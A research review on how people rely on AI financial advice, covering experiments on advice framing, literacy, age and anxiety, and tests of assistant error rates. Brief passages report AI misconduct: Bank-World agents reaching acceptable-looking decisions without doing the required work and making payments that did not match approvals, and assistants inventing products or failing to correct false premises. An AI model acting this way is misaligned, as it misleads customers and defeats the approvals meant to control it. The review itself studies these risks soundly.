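The experiment with the most realistic setting took place in two branches of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, recruited customers visiting the branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. The bank was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans. Each customer saw ten real loans from a lending platform, with details such as the amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and occupation, and decided whether to invest €100 in each. The customer then received advice on every loan and decided again.

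The AI was a neural network that estimated the chance of a borrower defaulting, not a chatbot, and it was correct about 73% of the time in tests. Yang and colleagues produced a second set of advice by having 27 of the bank's own advisers assess loans, see the AI's risk rating and then give a final recommendation. Customers received, at random, either the AI's advice, the joint advice described as the work of a banker using AI, or the same joint advice described as a banker's alone.

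Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to make a final decision that matched the advice when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. Part of this difference could have come from the advice itself, because the bankers had changed some of the AI's ratings. But on the four loans where both sets of advice were identical, 79% of final decisions matched the advice with a banker involved and 68% without one. Both percentages include some decisions that customers would have made without the advice.

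Customers were about as likely to follow advice they thought came from a banker alone as advice they thought came from a banker and AI together, so they were probably not reasoning that a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested this further in an online experiment with 100 German speakers, who all received the same advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. They concluded that a banker's involvement worked mainly by making people feel more comfortable with the advice, not by changing how accurate they thought it was.

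In the branches, customers earned more by following the advice. Those who received joint advice earned about 45% more than those who received the AI's advice alone, and 7 of the 10 recommendations in each set were right. Yang and colleagues warn that the same tendency to follow joint advice would hurt customers if the advice were unreliable. The main comparison doesn't measure overreliance, because it doesn't separate the three wrong recommendations in each set from the right ones.

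The experiment suggests that a human presence can make people accept advice more readily without making the advice any better. The savings bank's bankers had looked at the loans, but a firm that wrote "checked by our team" above its chatbot's answers might get a similar effect from a very light check. The experiment did not test that wording. The customers were also dealing with researchers in a branch, about two years before most people had used a language model, and many may have found advice from an AI strange.

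### The same advice in different words

A bank can also change how an answer sounds. In an experiment with 285 US adults, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha tested the style of financial advice separately from the name attached to it. They reported the results in two papers, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) and *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026). Their findings are not independent because both papers analyse the same people's answers.

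Participants read short stories about people facing financial decisions on subjects such as credit card debt, travel insurance and emergency savings. Each story came with advice in one of three styles. A general-purpose model, GPT-5.3 Instant, wrote the AI version in a neutral voice with many conditional statements. The researchers then rewrote it by hand in the measured tone of a certified financial planner and in the chatty, anecdotal tone of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some participants saw a correct label naming the source, some saw a false one and some saw none. They rated each piece of advice on ten scales, covering how readable it was, how risky it seemed and whether they would feel comfortable following it.

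Kapadia and colleagues found that people preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of the ten scales. The differences were small to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the difference in willingness to follow the advice was 0.23. People preferred the planner's style on eight of the ten scales even when they saw no label, so the wording alone was enough to produce a preference. When participants later ranked all three versions of advice on a new story, 47% put the planner's first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's.

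Source labels had a smaller effect, mainly when they were false. In an exploratory comparison, people who saw the AI-style text labeled as a financial planner's rated its quality 0.47 standard deviations higher than people who saw the same text with no label. Only 7% of participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking, which is not much more than 10% of those who saw a label, since a third of the sample saw none. People may be poor judges of what influences them, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask them about it.

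These results show that style can change how willing people are to follow advice when the substance stays the same. They don't show over-reliance, because the researchers had checked that the advice was accurate. A firm can easily instruct a language model to write like a financial planner. If a bank did this, customers would probably accept more of its assistant's right answers, and there is no obvious reason why they would not also accept more of its wrong ones.

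Participants noticed differences between the writing styles most when the advice carried the AI label, and Kapadia and colleagues suggest that the label makes people read more critically. The evidence is only descriptive, but if they are right, customers who don't think of their bank's chatbot as AI, like some in Commonwealth's research, would lack that prompt to be careful.

### Does low financial literacy increase reliance?

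People with low financial literacy may defer to an assistant because they can't check what it says, or they may use assistants less because they distrust them or don't know what to ask. Research on other kinds of advice gives the second possibility some support. Choi and colleagues cite a large field study in which the investors who stood to gain most from unbiased advice were the least likely to obtain or follow it.

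Both predictions could be true, because one concerns whether people ask and the other concerns what they do with the answer. Suppose that an assistant gives the same wrong answer to anyone who asks it about early withdrawals from a savings account. Of 100 customers with low literacy, 40 ask and 80% of those believe the answer, so it misleads 32 people. Of 100 customers with high literacy, 60 ask and half believe it, so it misleads 30. The totals are almost the same, although a person with low literacy who asks is much more likely to be misled. If the bank then closes its phone line and everyone has to ask the assistant, the totals become 80 and 50, and distrust no longer protects the customers with low literacy. (All of these figures are invented.)

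The pension experiment tested participants' financial knowledge, but its analysis of the scores shows almost nothing about how people with low financial literacy responded to the advice. Participants answered five questions on financial literacy and six puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and on average they got between six and seven of the eleven right. The analysis only compared people who answered all eleven correctly with everyone else, so someone with one right answer was in the same group as someone with ten. The perfect scorers moved slightly closer to the recommendation than the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

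Three separate questions tested whether participants understood the product table, and those scores did not detectably predict who followed the advice either. This result is a little more informative, because people needed to understand the table to judge the recommendation. However, a person can correctly find the highest return in a column without knowing whether 60% in risky funds is wise at their age.

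A limitation of the experiment on advice styles is that almost all participants were financially literate. They averaged 2.66 out of 3 on the standard financial literacy questions, so at least 66% answered all three correctly. Two-thirds had also used AI for their personal finances at least once. Kapadia and colleagues found that participants with higher literacy scores thought the source of the advice was slightly more knowledgeable, and that their trust in the advice was slightly more strongly linked to their willingness to follow it.

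These effects were small, and they don't support the idea that people with low literacy defer more. Literate people may have recognised good advice, which would be appropriate reliance. A test with only accurate advice can't distinguish this from a general readiness to agree.

Participants also rated someone with limited financial knowledge as more likely to misunderstand the AI-style advice than the planner-style advice, by 0.30 standard deviations. They had good financial knowledge themselves and were guessing about other people. If they were right, some of the harm to customers with low financial literacy may come from misreading accurate answers rather than from overreliance, though complaints about the two might look the same.

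### Testing people with bad advice

Few experiments on AI financial advice give people clearly wrong advice and compare how those with low and high literacy respond. Such advice is hard to design because a portfolio that is too risky for one person may suit another. One solution is to offer two funds that track the same index and differ only in their fees, so that there is no good reason to pick the more expensive one. *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) describes a study in which 3,700 participants set up fictional fund savings plans, to test whether AI could improve their choices or steer them wrong. Dividing participants in a test like this by literacy would show directly which group is more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

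*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), a smaller lab study, shows how hard bad advice can be to detect. Participants consulted language models that acted as investment advisers. One was conscientious and another extroverted, though participants didn't know this. They trusted the extroverted adviser more, although it gave worse advice. They also couldn't tell an adviser that took their preferences into account from one that didn't, even though the personalised one led them to better decisions.

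That second result suggests that bank customers may also not notice when an answer ignores their circumstances. The benefit of personalisation also depended on the adviser having accurate information about what the investor wanted. People who find financial language hard may struggle to supply that information, so they may get worse answers regardless of how much they rely on them. In simulations that MIT Sloan describes, advice based on questions from people with low financial literacy led to 4.11% less wealth at age 60 than advice based on questions from people with high literacy.

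The claim that low literacy increases overreliance on AI financial advice therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on evidence from other fields, such as the experiment in which inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than experienced ones. The claim is reasonable, and a bank would be wrong to cite the pension or advice-style experiments as evidence that literacy makes no difference, because neither could have detected a difference in overreliance.

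### Real losses, repeated use and vulnerable people

Nobody in these experiments could lose their own savings. The South Korean participants invested an imaginary pension for a small bonus, and the German bank customers used money from the researchers. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand to an adviser at a fictional online bank, which was either an AI or a human. They then learned that their imaginary investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year.

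Real losses could change behaviour in either direction. People may check advice more carefully when their own money is at stake, and participants in the advice-style experiment worried more about harm when the decision in the story was a big one. But Yang and colleagues found that a banker's involvement had its clearest effect on the riskier loans. People may respond to a decision that feels dangerous by seeking reassurance from someone rather than examining the evidence more closely.

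The experiments were also one-off sessions, while a customer may use her bank's assistant for years. If she catches it in a mistake, she may stop trusting it, as the early work on algorithm aversion suggests. If it answers 50 simple questions about her balance correctly, she may no longer be checking its answers by the time she asks something harder. Which happens depends partly on how soon she discovers mistakes, and in finance that can take a long time. A wrong answer about what a home insurance policy covers may go unnoticed until the customer makes a claim.

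The pension, savings bank and advice-style experiments also used fixed recommendations, and participants didn't write their own questions. They therefore couldn't build a mistaken assumption into a question or press the adviser until it agreed with them, both of which are easy to do in a chat window.

The main limitation of these experiments is that most participants were not financially vulnerable customers. The advice-style experiment recruited US residents aged 18 to 70 who had already completed at least 100 online studies, so it left out the oldest customers and anyone uncomfortable with online forms. The savings bank study recruited people who could visit a branch and spare 15 minutes. Choi and colleagues excluded anyone who was unemployed or self-employed. They also blocked phones because the table of products wouldn't fit on the screen.

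## Experiments on age and anxiety

Psychologists have compared how older and younger people use advice, and how anxious and calm people use it, but mostly with tasks such as screening luggage, guessing rents and counting coins. None of the experiments below involved a bank's assistant, and most did not involve a language model. The results on age are mixed. Some experiments found that older people rely more on advice or automation, several found no difference, and one suggests that older people rely too little. Nearly all the results on anxiety suggest that it increases reliance, but most of them come from a single paper, and two of its three authors say they don't have the data needed to reproduce it.

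### Aids that sometimes fail

Researchers who study automation have often expected older people to over-rely on it. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reviews earlier work and concludes that older adults tend to trust and depend on imperfect automation too much. In one simulation, a computer reminded people to take their medicines but sometimes skipped a dose or got the amount wrong. Older adults trusted the computer more than younger adults did and made more errors.

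Other experiments suggest the opposite. When people watched driving videos with a monitoring aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time, older adults' trust depended more on the aid's accuracy than younger adults' did. *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* describes a simulated luggage check with 45 young and 45 elderly adults. Some of them had an aid that caught 90% of the targets in the x-ray images but also raised a false alarm on 25% of the images without a target. The aid made young people better at telling which images contained targets but did not help older people, who seem to have used it too little, although both groups thought it equally reliable. A bank customer can also lose money by relying too little on an assistant, for example if she disbelieves it when it correctly tells her she can still cancel a policy for a full refund.

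### How far older people move towards advice

The clearest sign that older people give advice more weight comes from an experiment about rents. In *The weight of advice in older age*, Bailey, Ebner and colleagues (2020) asked 57 students aged 18 to 37 and 56 people aged 62 to 84, all living in Sydney, to guess the weekly rent of 72 flats in Melbourne. After each guess, they saw an estimate supposedly from either a Melbourne estate agent or someone with no experience of the market, then guessed again.

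Older people moved further towards the advice, especially when it came from the novice, even though their own first guesses were more accurate on average and they expressed a stronger preference for making decisions alone. For the estate agent's advice, the age difference was borderline (p = 0.051).

Every estimate that participants saw was the flat's actual rent, whoever had supposedly supplied it, so older people improved their answers by moving towards it, even though this looks like overreliance. The experiment still suggests that they paid less attention to who was advising them, which would have made their answers worse if the novice had been wrong.

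The same research group has since found no age difference in two experiments. In Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, 156 Australians guessed the number of coins in 12 jars, saw advice from an unnamed source, and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.63 among young adults, 0.67 among middle-aged adults and 0.62 among older adults. Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, used a similar task with 132 people and again found no age difference. Participants in both experiments came from online panels, so the older ones may have been unusually comfortable with computers.

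In the 2024 coin experiment, older participants rated the accuracy of the advice at 2.82 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among younger participants, yet they shifted their answers just as far towards it. If bank customers behave the same way, older customers who say in surveys that they doubt chatbots may still act on a chatbot's advice.

Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2024), in *Older adults' decision-making following bad advice*, tested bad advice, whereas the advice about rents and coins was always accurate. The 54 older and 59 young adults drew 100 cards from four decks, two of which, A and B, lost money in the long run. The researchers advised some participants always to choose deck A, advised others always to choose deck B, and gave the rest no advice. Deck B, for example, paid $100 in play money on every card but took back $1,250 about once in ten cards, so ten cards lost $250 on average.

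Both age groups followed the bad advice at first and then abandoned it, with no detectable difference between them. Older people chose the losing decks slightly more often overall, but bad advice did not widen the gap. The experiment was a little too small to detect even a medium-sized difference reliably, so it can't rule out a modest one.

People recovered faster when losses were frequent. Participants whom the researchers had steered to deck A, which had frequent losses, chose it more often than the no-advice group did, but only for the first 20 cards. For deck B, which had rare but large losses, the effect lasted for 60 cards. Participants saw the result of every card within seconds, whereas bank customers may not discover a mistake for months.

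### Older people and ChatGPT's arguments

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested whether ChatGPT could change people's minds about two moral dilemmas. The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. In one dilemma, a person can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. After giving an answer, each participant watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against it, read the argument aloud and answered again.

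| Dilemma | Younger people who changed sides | Older people who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the switch | 23% | 39% |
| Pushing the man | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in changing sides could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Tamura and colleagues also measured how far people moved along a six-point scale. Older people moved significantly further, but only in the switch dilemma. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance and describe the tests as exploratory.

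These dilemmas have no correct answer, so changing sides is not overreliance and may reflect an open mind. The study also had no comparison group that heard the same arguments from a person, or that answered twice without hearing any. Someone who changes a moral opinion after talking to ChatGPT might still keep a belief about her own overdraft, because she has years of bank statements to support it.

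### Why age might matter

If older people do rely more on chatbots, one reason could be that they have less experience with them. In Tamura and colleagues' sample, 84% of the younger people had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older people. Prior use did not predict who changed sides. But only nine younger people had never used a language model, and only nine older people had used one, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of age from that of experience.

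Memory is the explanation researchers have tested most directly. If weak working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) were the cause, older people with better working memory should cope better when automation fails. Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, found that older adults with better working memory performed better when the automation was right, but that all of them performed poorly when it was wrong. In the rent experiment, older people with weaker working memory rated the novice's advice as more valuable, but memory did not detectably predict how far they moved towards it. Tamura and colleagues found that older people who changed sides on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests, but they found no such pattern among those who changed sides on the switch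 dilemma.

Another possibility is that older people check more slowly and stop checking when they are busy. The experiments on rents, coins and ChatGPT did not vary how busy people were, so they can't test this. In an experiment that did vary workload, unreliable automation harmed both age groups only when the workload was low, whereas this explanation predicts more harm when it is high.

Older people might also treat a chatbot as a conversational partner and feel rude contradicting it. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, 2012) came closest to testing this. Participants answered questions about diabetes with a plain aid, a slightly human-like aid or no aid. The human-like features affected trust mainly among younger people, but affected how much both age groups depended on the aid. Comparing the two aids isolates the effect of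 a human-like appearance, but can't establish whether politeness caused it, since people may also assume that something human-like knows more.

Low confidence does not seem to explain the age results either. In the ChatGPT experiment, older people were more confident in their first answers than younger people but, if anything, changed those answers more. In the 2025 coin experiment, older people were less confident than younger people but did not take more advice.

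### What anxiety did to advice taking

The main evidence on anxiety comes from Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, which reports eight experiments. *Worry at Work*, Brooks's doctoral thesis (2013), gives the full details. In the first experiment, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. Half then watched a film clip of a mountain-climbing accident, and half watched a documentary about fish. The students could ask to see another participant's guesses before guessing again.

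In the anxious group, 90% asked for the advice, compared with 72% in the calm group. Among those who asked, the average weight of advice was 0.55 for anxious people and 0.39 for calm people. The climbing accident in the anxious group's clip had nothing to do with the strangers' weights, so it gave nobody a good reason to value the advice more. A later experiment added a group who watched a clip that made them angry, and they took less advice than calm people, so unpleasant feelings in general can't explain the result.

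Gino and colleagues think anxious people rely more on advice because they have less confidence in themselves. In another experiment, 122 people guessed the value of coins in jars. Some wrote about an occasion that had made them very anxious, and others about a typical evening. The average weight of advice was 0.61 in the anxious group and 0.36 in the other. Anxiety also slowed people down on a colour-naming test, but their lower self-confidence, not their slowness, predicted how much advice they took. If this is right, giving an anxious customer a reason to trust her own judgement might help her more than giving her extra time to read an answer.

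Four of the experiments tested whether anxious people could tell good advice from bad. The table shows three of them.

| What participants saw | Measure | Calm people | Anxious people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable estimate | Rated quality, out of 7 | 5.44 | 5.56 |
| An unreasonable estimate | Rated quality, out of 7 | 3.86 | 5.29 |
| An adviser who had been accurate 80% of the time | Weight of advice | 0.34 | 0.56 |
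| An adviser who had been accurate 50% of the time | Weight of advice | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| An adviser paid for the participant's accuracy | Weight of advice | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| An adviser paid more if the participant guessed too high | Weight of advice | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Calm people discounted the bad estimate and the two dubious advisers, while anxious people hardly distinguished good estimates and advisers from bad ones. Anxiety raised the weight of advice more for the less accurate adviser (by 0.49) than for the more accurate one (by 0.22).

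The figures from the two experiments on advisers need careful interpretation because everyone received the same estimates, whatever they heard about the adviser. The warning that anxious people ignored was therefore misleading. The fourth experiment measured how much weight people gave to estimates that were far too high or too low. Calm people discounted these estimates and anxious people did not, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

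### How far to trust the anxiety results

The effects are large and consistent, but they need to be reproduced by someone else before anyone relies on them heavily. Many Co-Authors is a project that asked Francesca Gino's co-authors about the data behind the papers they wrote with her. It publishes their answers without checking them. Brooks and Schweitzer told the project that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they didn't know whether she was involved in collecting it for the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results.

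Their answers don't show that anything is wrong with the anxiety data, but they matter because Data Colada, a blog that examines the reliability of behavioural research, reported anomalies in a different dataset that Gino, or someone using her credentials, had posted in 2015. In that file, 20 students had supposedly answered a question about their year of study with "Harvard". Brooks's thesis also contains an apparent inconsistency. Brooks writes that people made anxious by music were less confident, but reports averages of 3.62 for anxious people and 3.00 for calm people. This may be a typing error, but readers can't tell without the data.

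Independent work gives some support to part of the explanation, that people who doubt their own answer accept more advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to change people's answers. When participants got no feedback on whether the model had been right, the models changed their beliefs 89% of the time if participants' initial confidence was low and 44% of the time if it was high. The two figures come from separate experiments, so confidence may not explain the whole difference. Tamura and colleagues found that less confident people changed sides more often in the switch dilemma. But in the 2024 coin experiment, people's initial confidence did not detectably predict how much advice they took.

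This evidence concerns low confidence from any cause, so it does not show whether anxiety lowers confidence enough to change what a person does with a chatbot's answer. Anyone repeating the anxiety experiments online would also need to check that participants feel anxious. In a 2025 experiment, Leon and colleagues asked people to write about a time they had felt angry or grateful, a method similar to the one Gino and colleagues used, but the task did not produce the intended emotions.

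### Passing anxiety, anxiety disorders and debt

Gino and colleagues studied state anxiety, a passing feeling such as a blocked card might cause. People with an anxiety disorder, by contrast, feel anxious often and may have found ways of coping. They might be so used to doubting themselves that one more worry changes little. They might also ask the same question repeatedly for reassurance, and a language model could give them a slightly different answer each time. We can't tell from the study's film clips and writing tasks which of these responses is more likely.

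Depression often accompanies anxiety, but the evidence linking it to advice taking is weak. In their 2024 coin experiment, Leon and colleagues found no overall link between depressive symptoms and advice taking. Among people who had not recently tried to change or accept their emotions, those with more symptoms took more advice (a correlation of 0.44). However, this analysis was exploratory, and the paper's abstract contradicts its results section by reporting the link among people who had tried.

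Debt stress can last for months and concerns the subject the customer is asking about, which distinguishes it from both a passing fright and an anxiety disorder. Brooks calls this kind of anxiety "directed", in contrast to the "incidental" anxiety that the film clips produced. Directed anxiety might have a stronger effect because the threat is real. But it might also make people check an answer more carefully, because they know what a mistake would cost.

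Some psychologists argue that a shortage of money takes up mental capacity that people need for making decisions. If so, a customer in debt may overlook a mistake because she is preoccupied. The coin-jar experiment with the colour-naming test gives a small reason to doubt this, since slower thinking did not predict advice taking. But the experiment made participants anxious for only a few minutes, so it is weak evidence about customers who have been in arrears for months.

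People in debt may also accept an answer because they can't wait for a better one. Suppose a customer has £40 left and asks her bank's assistant whether a direct debit will go out tonight. She may suspect the answer is wrong, but if the phone line doesn't open until morning, she has to act on it or guess. If she acts on it, an experimenter would record overreliance even though her judgement was sound, and the remedy would be a phone line that opens earlier.

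### From the laboratory to a bank chat

The findings on reliance come from simulated medicine and luggage checks, driving, card games, moral dilemmas and guesses about rents, weights and coins. Whether each finding applies to a bank chat depends on which features of the task produced it.

In the luggage experiment, participants could check the aid's result against the x-ray image, but a bank customer often has only the assistant's answer. Slow checking may therefore matter less in a chat, while knowing enough to find an answer implausible matters more. That knowledge depends on financial literacy and experience as much as on age. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

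The estimation tasks also asked people for their own answer first, which gave them something to defend. Customers in a chat usually have no answer of their own, so the weight of advice of 0.6 in the coin-guessing task may understate how far they will follow advice. The experiments with persuasive language models are closer to a chat, because the advice came in words and could concern more than a number. In one of them, people relied on the model 83% of the time from the first trial. Reliance fell to about chance only among people who were already very confident and who also got clear feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful, which bank customers seldom get.

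A bank's assistant also belongs to a company that sells accounts, loans and insurance. The closest match is the experiment with the adviser who gained from high guesses. Only calm people became more cautious in that experiment, and even they may not always do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Why you find it so hard to resist taking bad advice* describes an experiment in which a man offered 253 ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. Without advice, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he also disclosed that he would earn a bonus if they chose it, passengers trusted him less, but 42% chose it.

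Passengers may have felt awkward refusing a man in front of them who had just told them what he stood to gain. People probably feel less of this pressure from a chatbot, so a similar disclosure might not backfire in a banking app. Still, the result shows that people can comply with advice from someone they distrust.

### When the risk factors meet in one person

A customer can be old, anxious and unsure about financial terms all at once, and the effects need not simply add up. Suppose that calm, financially literate customers accept 30% of an assistant's wrong answers, and that either anxiety or low literacy alone raises this to 50%. If the effects add up, an anxious customer with low literacy accepts 70%. She might accept 90% if anxiety makes her doubt herself and she lacks the knowledge to recover. She might also accept only 55%, because someone who can't spot the errors would have accepted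 most of them anyway. (These figures are invented.)

Risk factors can also have opposite effects. Anxious students asked for advice more often, while many older people avoid AI altogether. An anxious 75-year-old might therefore ask her bank's assistant a question she would normally take to a branch, and we can't infer from either result alone how she would treat the answer.

Researchers have tested a few of these combinations, though not thoroughly. Gino and colleagues found no sign that age changed their results, but most of their participants were students in their early twenties. The best test of age was the experiment on rating good and bad estimates, which had 103 adults with an average age of 45. In their 2024 coin experiment, Leon and colleagues found no evidence that depressive symptoms affected older people's advice taking more than younger people's. Their older participants had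 few symptoms on average, which made such an effect harder to detect.

Neither research team measured participants' financial literacy. Testing age, literacy and anxiety together would require eight groups, one for each combination of older or younger, high or low literacy, and made anxious or kept calm. With 50 people per group, the experiment would have 400 participants, as many as the South Korean pension experiment. That would probably still be too few to detect anything but a large interaction among the three factors.

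## Tests of what the assistants say

The harm from overreliance depends on how often assistants give wrong or unsuitable answers, and to which questions. Tests of general-purpose assistants in 2025 and 2026 found that their answers about money were often wrong or incomplete. Few published tests cover banks' and insurers' own assistants, and most of those measure whether customers found the assistant helpful rather than whether its answers were right.

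### Error rates on money questions

Saturn, a UK financial technology firm, put 121 financial questions to 18 AI models. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that about 57% of the answers were incorrect or incomplete, rising to 88% for complex questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave pension advice that could have led to a tax charge of £17,500. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

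Trade press reports such as Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) treated every failure as a wrong answer, but an incomplete answer may do no harm if the missing part doesn't apply to the customer. Customers also can't tell from the 57% figure whether they would do better to phone their bank, since its staff might give incomplete answers to hard pension questions too.

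The figure also depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose that half of Saturn's questions were complex. The failure rate on the other half would then be 26%. Customers who asked a complex question only one time in ten would get a wrong or incomplete answer about 32% of the time, not 57%. (Saturn's actual mix may be different.)

Which?, the UK consumer organisation, used more everyday questions in a 2026 test. It asked the free versions of five assistants 15 questions chosen from search trends. Researchers marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy and for four other qualities, such as clarity. An earlier Which? test, in September 2025, covered 40 questions, only some of them about money.

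| Assistant | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Accuracy score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, but this doesn't show that it got worse, because the questions and the marking had changed. Such rankings are of little help to a customer deciding which assistant to trust.

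An accuracy score of 60% would not necessarily mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. An assistant could score 60% by giving nine perfect answers and six worthless ones, or by giving 15 answers that each contained a moderate mistake, so that none was fully correct.

Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different results in its own testing with web search turned on. That may be true, but it only helps customers whose ChatGPT searches the web before answering.

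All five assistants explained equity release (borrowing against the value of a home) fairly accurately and did well on paying off debt and on the value of the state pension. They did worse when the right answer had recently changed or depended on the country. ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

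When the researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look at the previous 60 to 180 days of medical history. UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A customer who relied on the assistant's answer might leave a heart condition off her application, and her insurer could later refuse her claim.

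Experts interviewed for *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) thought that AI can get the fundamentals of personal finance right but may struggle with nuanced questions. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the FCA, tested how well two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote simple definitions of terms such as "annuity". FCA staff rated more than 90% of the definitions 4 or 5 out of 5.

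*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) analysed 504 answers from small models built for personal finance and found that their main weakness was invented facts, especially about local regulations and tax. Yet the answers were well organised and sympathetic, and they included the amounts and dates the person had mentioned. An answer that refers to a customer's £3,000 debt can therefore seem tailored to her and still get the law wrong.

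### Banks' and insurers' own assistants

The Lending Standards Board's mystery shoppers made 190 visits to the webchats of ten UK banks and lenders. Of those who dealt with a chatbot, 41% found it helpful or very helpful and the rest found it unhelpful or very unhelpful. The shoppers felt that 57% of chatbots had picked up hints of financial difficulty, compared with 73% of human agents, and that 31% of chatbots had addressed hints of vulnerability, compared with 50% of human agents.

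In one example, a customer wrote that they had just lost their job and might struggle to make a payment. The chatbot asked them to try a few key words instead, and failed again when they rephrased the message. A customer who gets replies like that may give up and miss the payment.

The shoppers were also more comfortable with technology than many vulnerable customers, since 70% rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. The Lending Standards Board won't repeat the exercise, because its work ended with *Mind the Gap* (2025).

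For the 2026 benchmark BehindLogin, researchers watched verified customers use the chatbots in their own banking apps. The news site DIGIT reports that the chatbots did not consistently understand what customers wanted, and that customers sometimes had to use another channel to finish a task. JD Power surveyed 18,028 US bank and credit card customers between January and March 2026. According to CXM's *US Bank App AI Assistants Handle Simple Jobs but Leave Customers Stuck*, the assistants handled routine requests well but failed when customers tried to report fraud or dispute a charge. If the experiments on anxiety are right, customers are also more willing to accept what an assistant tells them at these moments.

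Kindlee, a company that audits financial firms' chatbots, has tested insurers as well as banks. According to The Canary's *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026), Kindlee held 98 conversations with the chatbots of nine firms, including Aviva, Allianz, HSBC and Santander, while posing mostly as vulnerable customers. It classed 82.7% of its conversations with these imagined customers as severe or critical failures. That percentage deserves little weight, because Kindlee sells such audits, uses its own scoring index and held only about 11 conversations per firm. But one of its examples shows how an instruction that might suit most customers can be useless to a vulnerable one. A chatbot told an elderly customer to log in to online banking after she had said that she had no digital access.

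Firms could publish better figures on their assistants' errors, but any published error rate needs a definition of what counts as an error. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts checked 747 conversations with a working customer-support assistant. They found at least one failure to address the customer's needs in 25.9% of conversations with the control version and 9.3% of those with a newly trained version. A separate check of the new version found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. A firm could truthfully advertise either 9.3% or 0.7%. These figures may not carry over to banking.

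Assistants that take actions need to be tested on those actions as well as on their answers. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents 50 banking tasks, which they attempted 1,600 times in total. The agents often reached an acceptable decision without doing the required work, misused information they had read, or made payments that did not match an approval. A test of only their final answers would have missed some of these failures. The tasks were banking work rather than chats with customers, but a customer who lets an assistant move her money would face the same risk.

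One reason for the lack of tests may be that nobody had agreed what to test for. The US non-profit Consumer Reports surveyed existing evaluation methods in *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026). Its *Consumer Finance AI Standard* now sets out evaluation procedures, and argues that no earlier framework defined what consumers should expect from AI-powered financial products.

### Questions with a mistaken assumption

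An ISA is a UK account that lets people save or invest up to £20,000 a year without paying tax on the returns. In its 2025 test, Which? asked AI assistants, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a customer to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Meta AI scored lowest overall in the test, so a weaker assistant may catch a mistake that a stronger one misses, although the result of a single question could easily be a fluke.

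In March 2026 a Which? writer asked the free version of ChatGPT where to put a lump sum of £25,000. According to Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT suggested putting £20,000, the correct maximum, into a cash ISA and the rest into an instant-access account. ChatGPT may have improved in the intervening six months, but this question also contained no false figure, so it did not test whether ChatGPT would correct one.

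A model can have the right fact and still not correct a customer's mistake when the question is about something else. The customer with the £25,000 allowance asks how to invest it and mentions the allowance only as background, so a model that predicts a fitting reply will tend to write about investments. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) placed false claims inside routine requests and found that such requests suppress corrections that models can otherwise make.

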